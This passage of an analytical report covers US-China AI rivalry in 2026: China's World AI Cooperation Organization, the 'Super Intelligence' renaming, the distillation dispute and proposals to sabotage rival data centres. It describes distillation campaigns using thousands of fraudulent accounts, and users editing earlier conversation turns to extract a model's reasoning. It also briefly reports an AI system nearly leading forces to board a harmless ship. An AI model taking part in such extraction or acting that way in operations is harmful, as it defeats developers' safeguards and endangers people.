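Chen Zhimin, who belongs to a Fudan University base for the study of Xi's thought, says the organisation is needed because the world's many AI forums are fragmented and too weak. As a permanent body, it would turn occasional meetings into regular work on development strategies, rules, technical standards, training and joint research. Chen adds that it will follow the UN Charter, admit any country that wants to join and supplement the UN's AI bodies. Since 2024, China has also set up regional AI centres with the BRICS group of emerging economies, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and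 the countries of Southeast Asia, and it plans others for the Arab League, Africa and Latin America.

The organisation answers American dominance mostly by offering foreign governments something Washington does not: a place in its members' discussions of AI rules. The Trump administration wants those governments to buy American AI, while Beijing can offer them its own technology as well as that place. The offer looked better still in September 2026, when Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States firmly opposed any global mechanism to restrict AI, as reported in 中华网's *特朗普要给AI改名为SI 强调美国领先优势* (2026) ("Trump wants to rename AI as SI, stresses America's lead").

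The organisation is a much weaker answer to the chip controls. Chen describes no power that would let it stop a government from restricting exports, and the United States, the government Beijing most wants to stop, has not joined.

### Does openness serve Chinese influence?

Western critics think the contrast between American dominance and Chinese openness is overstated. The Just Security comparison accepts that the two plans sound completely different but argues that the underlying policies are converging. Both governments want faster AI adoption at home, state support for exports and open models, safety measures that don't slow companies down, market share abroad, and strong influence over technical standards. The comparison treats the World AI Cooperation Organization as part of an older Chinese strategy, now pursued with more confidence because "America First" has left a gap for China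 to fill.

The Chinese plan contains some evidence for this. One of its points commends "AI Plus", the name of Beijing's own programme for spreading AI through the Chinese economy. Another calls for a unified standard for computing power, and whoever supplies the machines would benefit from writing it. The plan also favours the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, but leaves each government to decide what is sensitive. Beijing has already used such discretion to restrict exports of algorithms that recommend content to users, starting in 2020.

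Chinese scholars can be franker than the plan. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, an international relations scholar at Renmin University, proposes using "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI early in the competition. He calls this encircling the cities from the countryside, after Mao's strategy for winning the civil war. Di is recommending a policy, not describing the current one, and his recommendation may even imply that Beijing was doing too little. But the essay shows that at least one well-placed Chinese scholar sees the developing world as territory to win.

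The Chinese reply has an official version and a combative one. Xi gave the official version in his July speech, describing China as a responsible major power that provides international public goods. Chen supports this with examples such as Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning system used in 30 countries, and argues that countries of every size have an equal right to develop AI and help write its rules.

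Wang Yiwei, also of Renmin University, gave Huanqiu the combative version in August 2026. He said Americans were anxious because China had broken a US monopoly, and he dismissed American open-source AI as fake. By giving its models away, he said, China had "smashed America's rice bowl" (砸了美国的饭碗) and obstructed America's "harvesting" of the world, including its own allies.

In this defence, Wang concedes the critics' main point, since a country that boasts of taking away a rival's livelihood is competing with it. Wang and Chen can still fairly claim that motive isn't the only thing that matters. A government that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers can keep running it after a quarrel with Beijing, whereas Washington can refuse the next licence for American chips. The terms also differ. Just Security reports that the White House planned to favour countries that joined "America's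 AI alliance" and aligned their export controls against American adversaries. Beijing has attached no such public condition to its open models or to membership of its organisation.

The two countries differ less on content. Beijing vets models for agreement with "core socialist values" and makes them refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, while the American plan used government purchasing to police what the administration regards as ideological bias. A ministry in a third country might reasonably prefer the Chinese offer for its price and because it requires no licence, without believing that China is acting out of generosity. So the official contrast is partly true of the terms on which the two countries share AI, but much less true of their reasons.

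### "It's not artificial, it's super"

Trump signed the renaming order on 29 September 2026. Federal agencies are to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" and "will not acknowledge" the old term, according to the text quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order applies the new name retroactively, referring to the previous administration's "SI policies".

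The order applies the new term to what US law already calls AI, though a reader in Beijing who took the term literally could be alarmed. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order borrows its definition from the existing statute on AI. That statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, including software that suggests films. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and the order adds no money and no programme to build anything. It requires Trump's science adviser to propose a new legal definition, by 28 November according to Inside the Suits, but only Congress could enact it.

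Trump's own explanations for the new term had little to do with China. In early December he said, "It's not artificial, it's super" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By then he had also called people who kept using the old term "the enemy", and several departments were still mixing the two terms on their websites.

Chinese state television took the change calmly. *中美AI“拐点”？* (2026) ("A 'turning point' for China and the US on AI?"), an edition of CCTV's *World Weekly*, broadcast Trump's explanation that "artificial" means fake, like the media. It noted that Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had sat beside Trump at a White House "Super Intelligence lunch" that day, then turned to the channel Xi and Trump had just agreed to create for discussing AI incidents. It quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on winning the race in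 military AI, but in a passage on accidents, next to a report that an AI system had nearly led American forces to board a harmless merchant ship. The summit had ended days before, so state television had good reason to be gentle.

### Mei Yang's state project

Mei Yang took the new name far more seriously. In *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* ("From 'Artificial Intelligence' to 'Super Intelligence'"), Mei (2026) argues that the United States is turning AI into a national project for strategic competition. The essay appeared on 15 October in 大湾区评论 ("Greater Bay Area Review") and has no official standing.

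Mei accepts that today's models fall well short of superintelligence and that the order keeps the old legal definition for now. Mei thinks this mismatch gives the word its political meaning. For decades American companies competed over technology, universities did the basic research, and the government paid for some of it and set the rules. AI now also depends on chip factories, power stations, military buyers and international rules, which no software company can arrange for itself. By putting a technology that does not yet exist into the language of government, Trump signals to Americans and foreign rivals that the state will now organise the contest.

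Mei has two main pieces of evidence besides the word itself. The first is that American technology companies adopted it at once. Huang, for example, began to call data centres "Super Intelligence factories". Mei sees this as a bargain in which companies get lighter regulation and government backing, and the state gets their cooperation. The second is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. It is a group of senior officials, led by the director of national intelligence, that reports directly to the president and the chief of staff. It reminds Mei of China's leading groups, each of which is set up under a top official for a national task and brings in whichever departments the task requires.

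Mei's comparison of the Force to a Chinese leading group is probably too generous. A leading group in Beijing would be expected to direct ministries and money. According to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), the Force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, which is the job of a review. Its members include the head of the government's personnel office and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that mostly deals with mergers and consumer fraud inside the United States. By December, Giella reported, the Force had issued guidance on how companies should comply with the law. It may yet direct agencies and money as a leading group would, but Mei was writing eleven days after its announcement.

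Another part of Mei's argument conflicts with the order. Mei thinks the new term separates present-day AI, which Washington wants to speed up, from "superintelligence", whose dangers it can leave to a later safety regime. Fear of future machines would then not lead to restrictions on today's industry. But the order uses the same name for both. If this has any effect on public fear, it might well increase it, because it applies to ordinary chatbots a word that many people know from warnings about extinction. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who opposes the order, does want Mei's distinction, and said that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near real superintelligence. A new statutory definition could still create the two tiers that Mei describes.

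Mei's essay mainly supports the hegemony reading of American aims. In Mei's account, Washington wants to keep its technological lead and fears that public worry about AI will weaken it. The editors' introduction gives a little support to the containment reading, predicting that the United States will try to deny China development while working with it to prevent disasters. The editors also write that the initiative will go to whichever country first turns its advantage in AI into national power. That makes speed important, but the country that gains the initiative can later lose it, and Mei treats superintelligence as too distant to decide the present contest. The central claim, that AI has become a state project, is about how Washington competes, and a state project could serve any of the three aims.

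Two weeks later *Global Times* published a more sceptical interpretation, *改名“超级智能”也绕不开AI治理* (2026) ("Renaming it 'Super Intelligence' won't get round AI governance"), by a researcher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology. The researcher also starts from the unchanged legal definition and calls the new name a "political banner". Presenting AI as high ground that America must seize first makes anyone who raises safety concerns look like an obstacle to the nation. It also gives companies an easy way to show loyalty while they keep arguing with the White House over speed and regulation.

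Abroad, the researcher argues, the term "super intelligence" helps Washington display support for its approach. The researcher cites a statement on science that uses the term, which the United States and sixteen other countries signed in Kyoto in early October. Most of the important policies, including the export packages and military purchasing, came before the term was adopted. The researcher doubts that companies will really hand decisions over to the government, or that partners will keep investing.

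This interpretation fits the order's limited legal effect better than Mei's, because a banner needs no budget or statute. Mei could answer that the Action Plan, the export packages and the Force add up to a state project whatever the order's legal effect. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo had also described a move "from technology to power" (从技术到权力) in Trump's AI strategy before the renaming. But in that case the evidence for a state project is those policies, and the new name adds very little to it.

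## The 2026 dispute over copying American models

By the time Trump gave AI its new name in September 2026, his administration had spent five months accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. The accusation concerns distillation, in which developers send an AI model a very large number of questions and train another, usually weaker, model to imitate its answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

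### The American case

In February, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation later that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1 per cent of the total.

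Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers who ran networks of fake accounts. It identified the companies from network addresses, shared payment methods and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The announcement describes this evidence but does not include the underlying records.

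Anthropic also argued that distillation strengthened the case for export controls on chips. It said people had wrongly taken rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls don't work, when that progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

The US government took up the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo of 23 April that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The State Department then reportedly sent Beijing a formal message.

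The threats became more specific after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Within a week Kratsios had accused Moonshot of building a "sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation, as quoted by Lawfare. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put sanctions and the Entity List "on the table", and Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that the administration still defended open models and "legitimate" distillation, and objected only to covert, industrial-scale copying. The formal investigation reported that week in Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* concerned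 how Chinese companies were getting American chips.

### From "technological coercion" to "AI hegemonism"

China's first ministry-level reply to the Kratsios memo was short. On 24 April, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the claims "utterly groundless" and urged Washington to "discard bias" and "stop technological coercion", according to China Daily's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). He did not say what the United States hoped to achieve by coercion. China had good reason to be brief, because Trump was due there for a summit three weeks later. At that summit, the two presidents agreed to start government talks on AI.

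In June Li Yan, the CICIR researcher who had rejected comparing the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, argued in People's Daily Online (2026) that Washington considers leadership in AI essential to its global leadership. In Li's account, Washington first tried to block technological and commercial exchanges, but this runs against the way science progresses and wins little support at home or abroad. Some Americans therefore turned to portraying China's AI industry as a threat to national security. Li thinks this stirs up hostility to China among Americans, supplies a justification for containment and helps to rally allies. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University added in the same article that American lobbying groups want to protect their companies' market share.

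Li combines two readings, treating leadership as America's aim and containment as its means. Li is right that talk of threats grew. In July, *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, complained that the chairman of the House committee behind the sanctions bill had cast China as AI's "supervillain". But Washington also continued its efforts to block technology, as the new chip rule of November showed. Li also treats the threat as invented, but does not address Anthropic's stated worry that distilled models would lose the safeguards that stop people from using them for bioweapons or cyberattacks.

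The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) gave a much sharper reply on 27 July. In its own English version of the statement, the ministry said the American accusations and threats "constitute a typical form of AI hegemonism" and told Washington to "correct its hegemonic mindset". It argued that Chinese companies had released their models very soon after the American ones, and that some Chinese models already led in certain capabilities. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

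In the text of MOFCOM (2026) republished by Sinocism, the Chinese phrase is 人工智能霸权主义. English versions include "AI hegemony", in Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), and "hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere", in CSET's translation.

The phrase was probably new at ministry level. No earlier ministry statement containing it is known, though the ministries publish so much that one could easily exist. The charge itself was old, since the Foreign Ministry had spoken of "sci-tech hegemony" in 2022 and Beijing was already accusing the Soviet Union of 霸权主义, "hegemonism", in the 1970s. The Commerce Ministry does seem to have chosen a stronger word in 2026 than in the closest earlier case. In May 2025 Washington warned companies around the world about using Huawei's AI chips, and the ministry objected that this interfered even with Chinese companies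 using Chinese chips in China. It called the warning 典型的单边霸凌行径, "typical unilateral bullying", as Huanqiu reported. The two phrases are built alike, and 霸凌 (bullying) shares its first character with 霸权 (hegemony), but hegemonism is the stronger charge because it implies an ambition to dominate that goes beyond a dispute over a single product.

The ministry maintained this position in September. On the 8th, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning about distillation that named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The reply, translated in MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), accused Washington of pursuing 科技霸权 (technological hegemony) and 算力垄断 (a monopoly on computing power). It also claimed the security agencies were serving the interests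 of "certain companies and capital".

### Why open models favour the language of hegemony

Washington can stop advanced chips from reaching China, so Chinese officials who complain about chip controls naturally say that America is holding China back. But once a Chinese company such as Moonshot has published a model's weights and people have downloaded them, nobody can take them back. Washington can only punish the developer or discourage others from using the model. Cai Cuihong told Guancha.cn that Washington would not need to announce a ban, because procurement rules, legal liability and security warnings could make Chinese models too risky for American companies.

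Such measures would hurt the models' users as well as China. That is why the ministry could cite American start-ups in its own defence, and why it said in September that Washington was preventing other countries from sharing in the benefits of AI. This complaint is about who may supply the world with AI, and not only about weakening China. Accusing the United States of hegemony is also compatible with boasting about Chinese models. China cannot easily claim that some of its models lead the field and also that the United States has succeeded in holding it back, but a United States that was losing its monopoly might well behave as the ministry described.

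The ministry's wording in 2026 fits this explanation. Talk of hegemony had faded from official replies about chips, but it returned in July and September when the subject was models. There are few statements to compare, so the pattern could also reflect how angry the ministry was each time. A threat to sanction China's most admired AI companies was likely to provoke strong words in any case.

The language of containment also persisted. The September statement ends by threatening countermeasures if Washington takes action to 遏压 Chinese AI companies, a word that combines the first character of 遏制 (contain) with the last of 打压 (suppress). Xinhua's English report, reprinted as Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), uses only "suppress".

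The ministry's use of "monopoly" also has a weakness. The dispute involves closed American models as well as open Chinese ones, and American companies can withhold their closed models much as Washington withholds chips. The ministry called the companies' geographic restrictions 霸王条款, literally "overlord clauses", an ordinary Chinese term for unfair contract terms. It said a few companies were taking for themselves AI resources that should be "openly and fairly accessible". That phrase fairly describes China's open models, but it is much harder to argue that a company has a duty to sell its product to competitors who want to copy it.

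### Denial and motive

The Commerce Ministry said that the accusations were false and that Washington made them to preserve its dominance. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a company might have copied Claude through fake accounts, and American officials might have seized on the copying to protect their lead.

In introducing its translation of MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), CSET noted that the ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. The denial is the weaker claim. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, but someone sure of the first would hardly need the second. The argument from release dates does little to support the denial, since MiniMax's alleged switch to a new model within 24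 hours suggests how quickly a company could start copying one.

*Global Times* reporters Chen and Li (2026) objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the security agencies had provided no evidence. A Reuters review published in November weakened that objection somewhat. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using the output of leading American models to train domestic ones (*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). This evidence comes from Chinese sources, so it does not depend on the word of an American competitor.

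Distillation does not necessarily explain Chinese success. Just Security's article favours sanctions, but concedes that the public record does not show how much any particular laboratory relied on distillation. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that Kimi K3 owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources. *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, argues that a model trained on another's answers may match it on particular tasks, but that the answers do not reveal how to design an efficient network. It adds that DeepSeek had published innovations of its own in that area. This is a sound reply to anyone who says that Chinese companies merely copy, but Anthropic's claim was narrower.

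The ministry's claim that the accusations had no legal basis was better supported. Distillation is not illegal, as Reuters reported, and the Fudan centre found no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. Anthropic alleged a breach of its terms of service and the use of fraudulent accounts.

The evidence for the charge of double standards is mixed. The Fudan centre's main example is Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor that turned out to be built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published the model's weights for others to build on, so Cursor at most failed to give credit. A better example is Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This weakens Anthropic's credibility on intellectual property, but it has no bearing on whether Moonshot used fake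 accounts.

Americans themselves supplied much of the evidence about their motives. Anthropic wrote that it supports export controls to help "maintain America's lead in AI". Bessent went further, in a remark Chen and Li quoted in September: "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Few senior American officials have come so close to saying that the race will have a final winner. Chen and Li presented the remark as a symptom of American anxiety, and the ministry did not respond to it. The next day the ministry complained that Washington wanted a world in which "only the US can win" (只能美国独赢), which was the closest it came to the decisive-advantage reading. In context, the complaint was about who would share in the benefits of AI, and the ministry did not suggest that the American lead could become permanent.

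Some American conduct fits the ministry's account of the motive less well. If the administration had only wanted a pretext to shut out Chinese competition, it would have had little reason to defend open models in the same week. The administration was also slow to act on its threats. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation.

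### The position in late November

American companies did more than the government to stop distillation. Anthropic, for instance, prevented users from editing the earlier part of a conversation, which Zhou says people had done to extract the model's reasoning. In November these measures coincided with the new American rule on renting chips abroad. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that together they delayed Z.AI's next large model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Moonshot, which usually took six months between major releases, expected to take a year or more if it lost all its computing power overseas. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* described a clampdown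 on both chips and "tokens", the units of text in which AI companies sell their models' output.

The containment reading fits these effects better than it did the July threats, because Americans were again withholding something Chinese developers needed. But private companies were now doing part of the withholding. The Commerce Ministry had promised countermeasures if the United States took action against Chinese companies over distillation, and a change in Anthropic's software is harder to retaliate against than sanctions.

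## American proposals to attack or sabotage AI data centres

A few American strategists have asked whether a country should sabotage or bomb the data centres where a rival is building AGI or superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that great powers would threaten to sabotage one another's projects, and argued that the threat could keep all of them from racing. In *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes considered how the United States might stop China from reaching AGI first.

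Neither text is government policy. The first drew little attention in China, while the second set off several days of angry coverage.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group whose *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the argument. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and put every country in danger. The rivals suffer either way, so they have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and the threat of sabotage may be enough to do that.

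Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first because the other would strike back. Under MAIM, a state could start with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which compares deterrence with racing, notes that the three treat physical ("kinetic") attacks as a last resort. It also explains that the idea is attractive because mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas in a race each side slows its rival to get ahead.

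The nuclear comparison has a weak point, because a nuclear power retaliates after an attack that is hard to miss, whereas a state practising MAIM has to act while its rival is still doing research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find that research harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if the big AI projects became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, which it calls dangerously unstable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that governments will be tempted by sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and so should agree on measures to keep it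 under control.

Few Chinese writers discussed American proposals to attack or sabotage AI data centres, and Duff found only six articles. A state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*, but Duff does not name it or describe what it argued, so its opinion of MAIM is unknown.

In June 2026 a second Chinese institute, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), summarised a RAND paper in its digest of foreign research, *CISS海外信息专报* (2026). Philip Root, who wrote the paper, used to run an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He modelled the race between the United States and China to AGI as a multi-stage game and compared it with the nuclear arms race. In his model, both countries would gain most from cooperating, but MAIM dominates, and each has a motive to damage the other's software and hardware. Root thought they could escape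 this only if both came to believe that misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology would eventually destroy them both. They might then agree to stop AGI from spreading.

The CISS entry shows that three months before the CNAS affair, Chinese security specialists could read in Chinese about Root's argument that China has a motive to sabotage American AI. CISS added no comment, so the entry doesn't show that anyone at Tsinghua agrees with Root.

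### What Stokes recommended

Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, does not predict when AGI will arrive, but assumes that it is imminent or already exists and considers what would follow. The report ends with nine recommendations to American policymakers, none of which mentions military strikes. One is to rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. Another is to "prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first". Stokes also wants diplomatic channels with China to discuss AI, including AGI.

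Stokes wants the government to consider the feasibility of a range of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures, including strikes on data centres, which could be preventive and come before China has AGI. Press accounts quote the central sentence as "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", along with a warning that bombing "would cross a major threshold that heretofore has not been crossed" in relations between the two countries. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

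Stokes recommends studying the option and preparing for it but does not recommend using it, and acknowledges that strikes could lead to a general war. But a government can order an attack more easily once it has chosen targets and decided what evidence it needs, and Chinese military planners would have to take that into account. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, an American non-profit, called striking data centres for what they might do in future "the height of recklessness".

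On 1 March 2026, drones hit three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

### From "consider" to "propose"

Most Chinese readers learned of the report third-hand. The *South China Morning Post*, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, covered it on 4 September under the headline "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first". Guancha published an article based on this coverage the same day but dropped the word "consider", using the headline "“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心" ("'The height of recklessness': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centres"). 中华网, a commercial portal, ran Guancha's article on its military channel.

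The article is more careful than its headline. Guancha writes that the report "publicly discusses" (公开讨论) military strikes. It also quotes Hartung at length and notes that a think tank's report is not a US government decision. But it leaves out Stokes's warning about general war, the recommendation to talk to China and the judgement that AGI would not automatically bring dominance.

| Account | Verb used for strikes | Mentions Stokes's warning of general war | Mentions that AGI may not bring dominance |
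|---|---|---|---|
| Stokes | "consider" | yes | yes |
| Guancha | "proposes" in the headline, "discusses" in the text | no | no |
| Kankan News | "proposes" | no | no |
| Hu Xijin, 4 September | "advocates" (鼓吹) | yes | no |
| Yam News (Taiwan) | "lists as an option" | yes | yes |

The last account in the table, *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), from the Chinese-language outlet Yam News, describes the report dramatically but accurately. It also mentions the recommendation to steal Chinese AGI technology. Guancha and Kankan left this out, although it would have suited them to contrast it with Washington's accusations that summer that Chinese companies were copying American models.

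Kankan News, a Shanghai state broadcaster's online service, published its item on 5 September under the headline *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) ("AI expert: wild talk of attacking Chinese data centres because America is rattled"). Stokes had asked what intelligence would justify extreme measures, but Kankan wrote that American agencies should assess what intelligence they need to carry out strikes on data centres. This is a smaller change than the headline verb, but it matters more because it turns a question about evidence into what sounds like choosing targets. Kankan's version has some basis, since Stokes does think the agencies would have to work out which facilities to hit and with what weapons, but a reader would not learn that Stokes also wanted a standard of proof.

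Kankan's expert, Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, thought the report reflected a current of American opinion that "weaponises" AGI and wants to contain and prevent it as if it were a nuclear weapon. Peng objected that the two are completely different, because AGI will be the foundation for almost all future technology, much like the internet today, and nobody would call the internet a weapon. Peng concluded that the United States was getting impatient in its competition with China.

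Part of this objection rests on a misunderstanding that began before Peng spoke. Stokes had mentioned nuclear weapons to make a point about method, that policymakers once learned the science first and then worked out the policy. Guancha presented the remark as a comparison with the proposed measures, and Kankan placed it right after the phrase "preventive strike". Peng still has a good point about the damage, since destroying a data centre that also serves hospitals and banks would do far more than stop a weapons programme. But the internet analogy doesn't settle the matter, because an American hawk could agree that AGI will underlie almost every technology and give that as the reason for not letting China have it first.

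### Hu Xijin's threat of retaliation

The harshest reply came from Hu Xijin, the retired editor of *Global Times*, in a column titled *若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026) ("If the US attacks Chinese data centres, China should hit back at its homeland"). Hu wrote that people like Stokes move between think tanks and government, and that Stokes was therefore not a lone fantasist. He saw the report as evidence of an extreme circle that would "do anything" to preserve American hegemony. As America's technological and economic lead shrinks, he argued, military force becomes the last option these people have.

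Hu wanted China to treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and to respond by attacking American bases and American-owned data centres in the Asia-Pacific. It should also hit targets in the United States itself, Hu argued, with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. Hu called for China to pass 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, and hoped it would do so sooner than the Pentagon's forecast of 2030. Hu presented all this as a way to prevent war by making a strike unthinkable. It could easily have the opposite effect, because American commanders could not tell from a missile's flight whether its warhead was conventional or nuclear.

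Hu no longer holds an official post and wrote explicitly as a private citizen, but the column helps explain why officials had kept quiet. According to Hu, neither Chinese nor American officials discuss scenarios of all-out confrontation in public. Hu therefore thought a retired journalist could speak instead, and hoped a Chinese think tank would publish a matching set of proposals.

No Chinese ministry appears to have responded to the CNAS report. The nearest official statement is the March protest over the Pentagon's reported interest in Chinese power grids, when Beijing conveyed "solemn concerns" to Washington and promised to take all necessary measures to protect its cybersecurity, according to *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms* (Zhao, 2026). Beijing may have responded in that case because the Pentagon, unlike Stokes, is part of the US government. The timing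 also favoured silence on the CNAS report, because the two governments were preparing for their first formal talks on AI safety in mid-September and Trump and Xi expected to meet on the 24th.

### If a rival's AGI is intolerable

Both American texts fit the decisive-advantage reading. Risking war with a nuclear power makes sense only if a rival's success might do irreparable damage, well beyond a few years of lost software sales. A Chinese reader could reasonably infer that Americans who think this way about a Chinese AGI also expect an American one to give the United States a decisive advantage.

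The inference is weaker than it looks. Stokes writes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail. Stokes probably sees preparing to bomb data centres as insurance against an unlikely disaster, since the preparation is otherwise hard to reconcile with this view. A state can also fear a rival's decisive advantage without wanting one itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to deter every state, including the United States, from seeking superintelligence on its own. Stokes's recommendations are more one-sided, as they include preparations to stop a Chinese AGI but no limit on an American one.

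The Chinese replies in early September mostly made other accusations. Hu wrote about hegemony and Peng about containment, while Guancha accused Americans of politicising and militarising technology. But on 13 September, Hu came much closer to the decisive-advantage reading. In *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (2026) ("America tried to suffocate China and suddenly lost its own breath"), Hu cited the Stokes report and wrote that Americans collectively believe that AGI is a decisive threshold and that whoever reaches it first will control everything. Hu disagreed, and asked where exactly the threshold was supposed to be. Hu argued that AGI would come gradually, and that a country would also need electricity, factories and supply chains to use it.

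That question is a problem for anyone planning a preventive strike. Stokes partly concedes this by allowing that AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor observable. If so, an attacker could strike too late to matter, or start a war over a system nowhere near AGI.

By the same reasoning, China could treat an American project as intolerable. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* restates the MAIM argument with China as the threatened country, which expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece in favour of MAIM, predicts that Xi would not "stand idly by if a U.S. monopoly on power was imminent". Hendrycks and colleagues accept this symmetry, since their scheme depends on it. It is more of a problem for Stokes, because the United States is some months ahead in the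 most capable models, so Beijing would probably have to decide before Washington whether to tolerate a rival's AGI.

No Chinese author appears to have argued publicly for preventive sabotage of American AI projects. Hu comes nearest, but every attack in the September columns is retaliation for an American one, and Hu never suggests that China should stop an American laboratory from finishing its work. CISS reported Root's finding that both sides have a motive for sabotage but did not apply it to Chinese policy. Hu's view suggests one reason for this silence, since someone who doubts that AGI is a decisive threshold has little cause to start a war over it. Another may be prudence, because a Chinese scholar who publicly advocated preventive sabotage would contradict Beijing's claim that it opposes turning technology into a weapon, and would give American hawks a quotation to use. If Chinese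 specialists do discuss the option, they probably do so in internal publications.

Chinese experts who have discussed such dangers with Americans have concentrated on mistakes. In September 2026, members of an unofficial dialogue between security experts from the two countries warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, which could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). MAIM would make that decision harder, because if governments routinely threatened covert sabotage, engineers would have to consider a foreign attack whenever a training run failed.

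## American calls to slow AI development, autumn 2026

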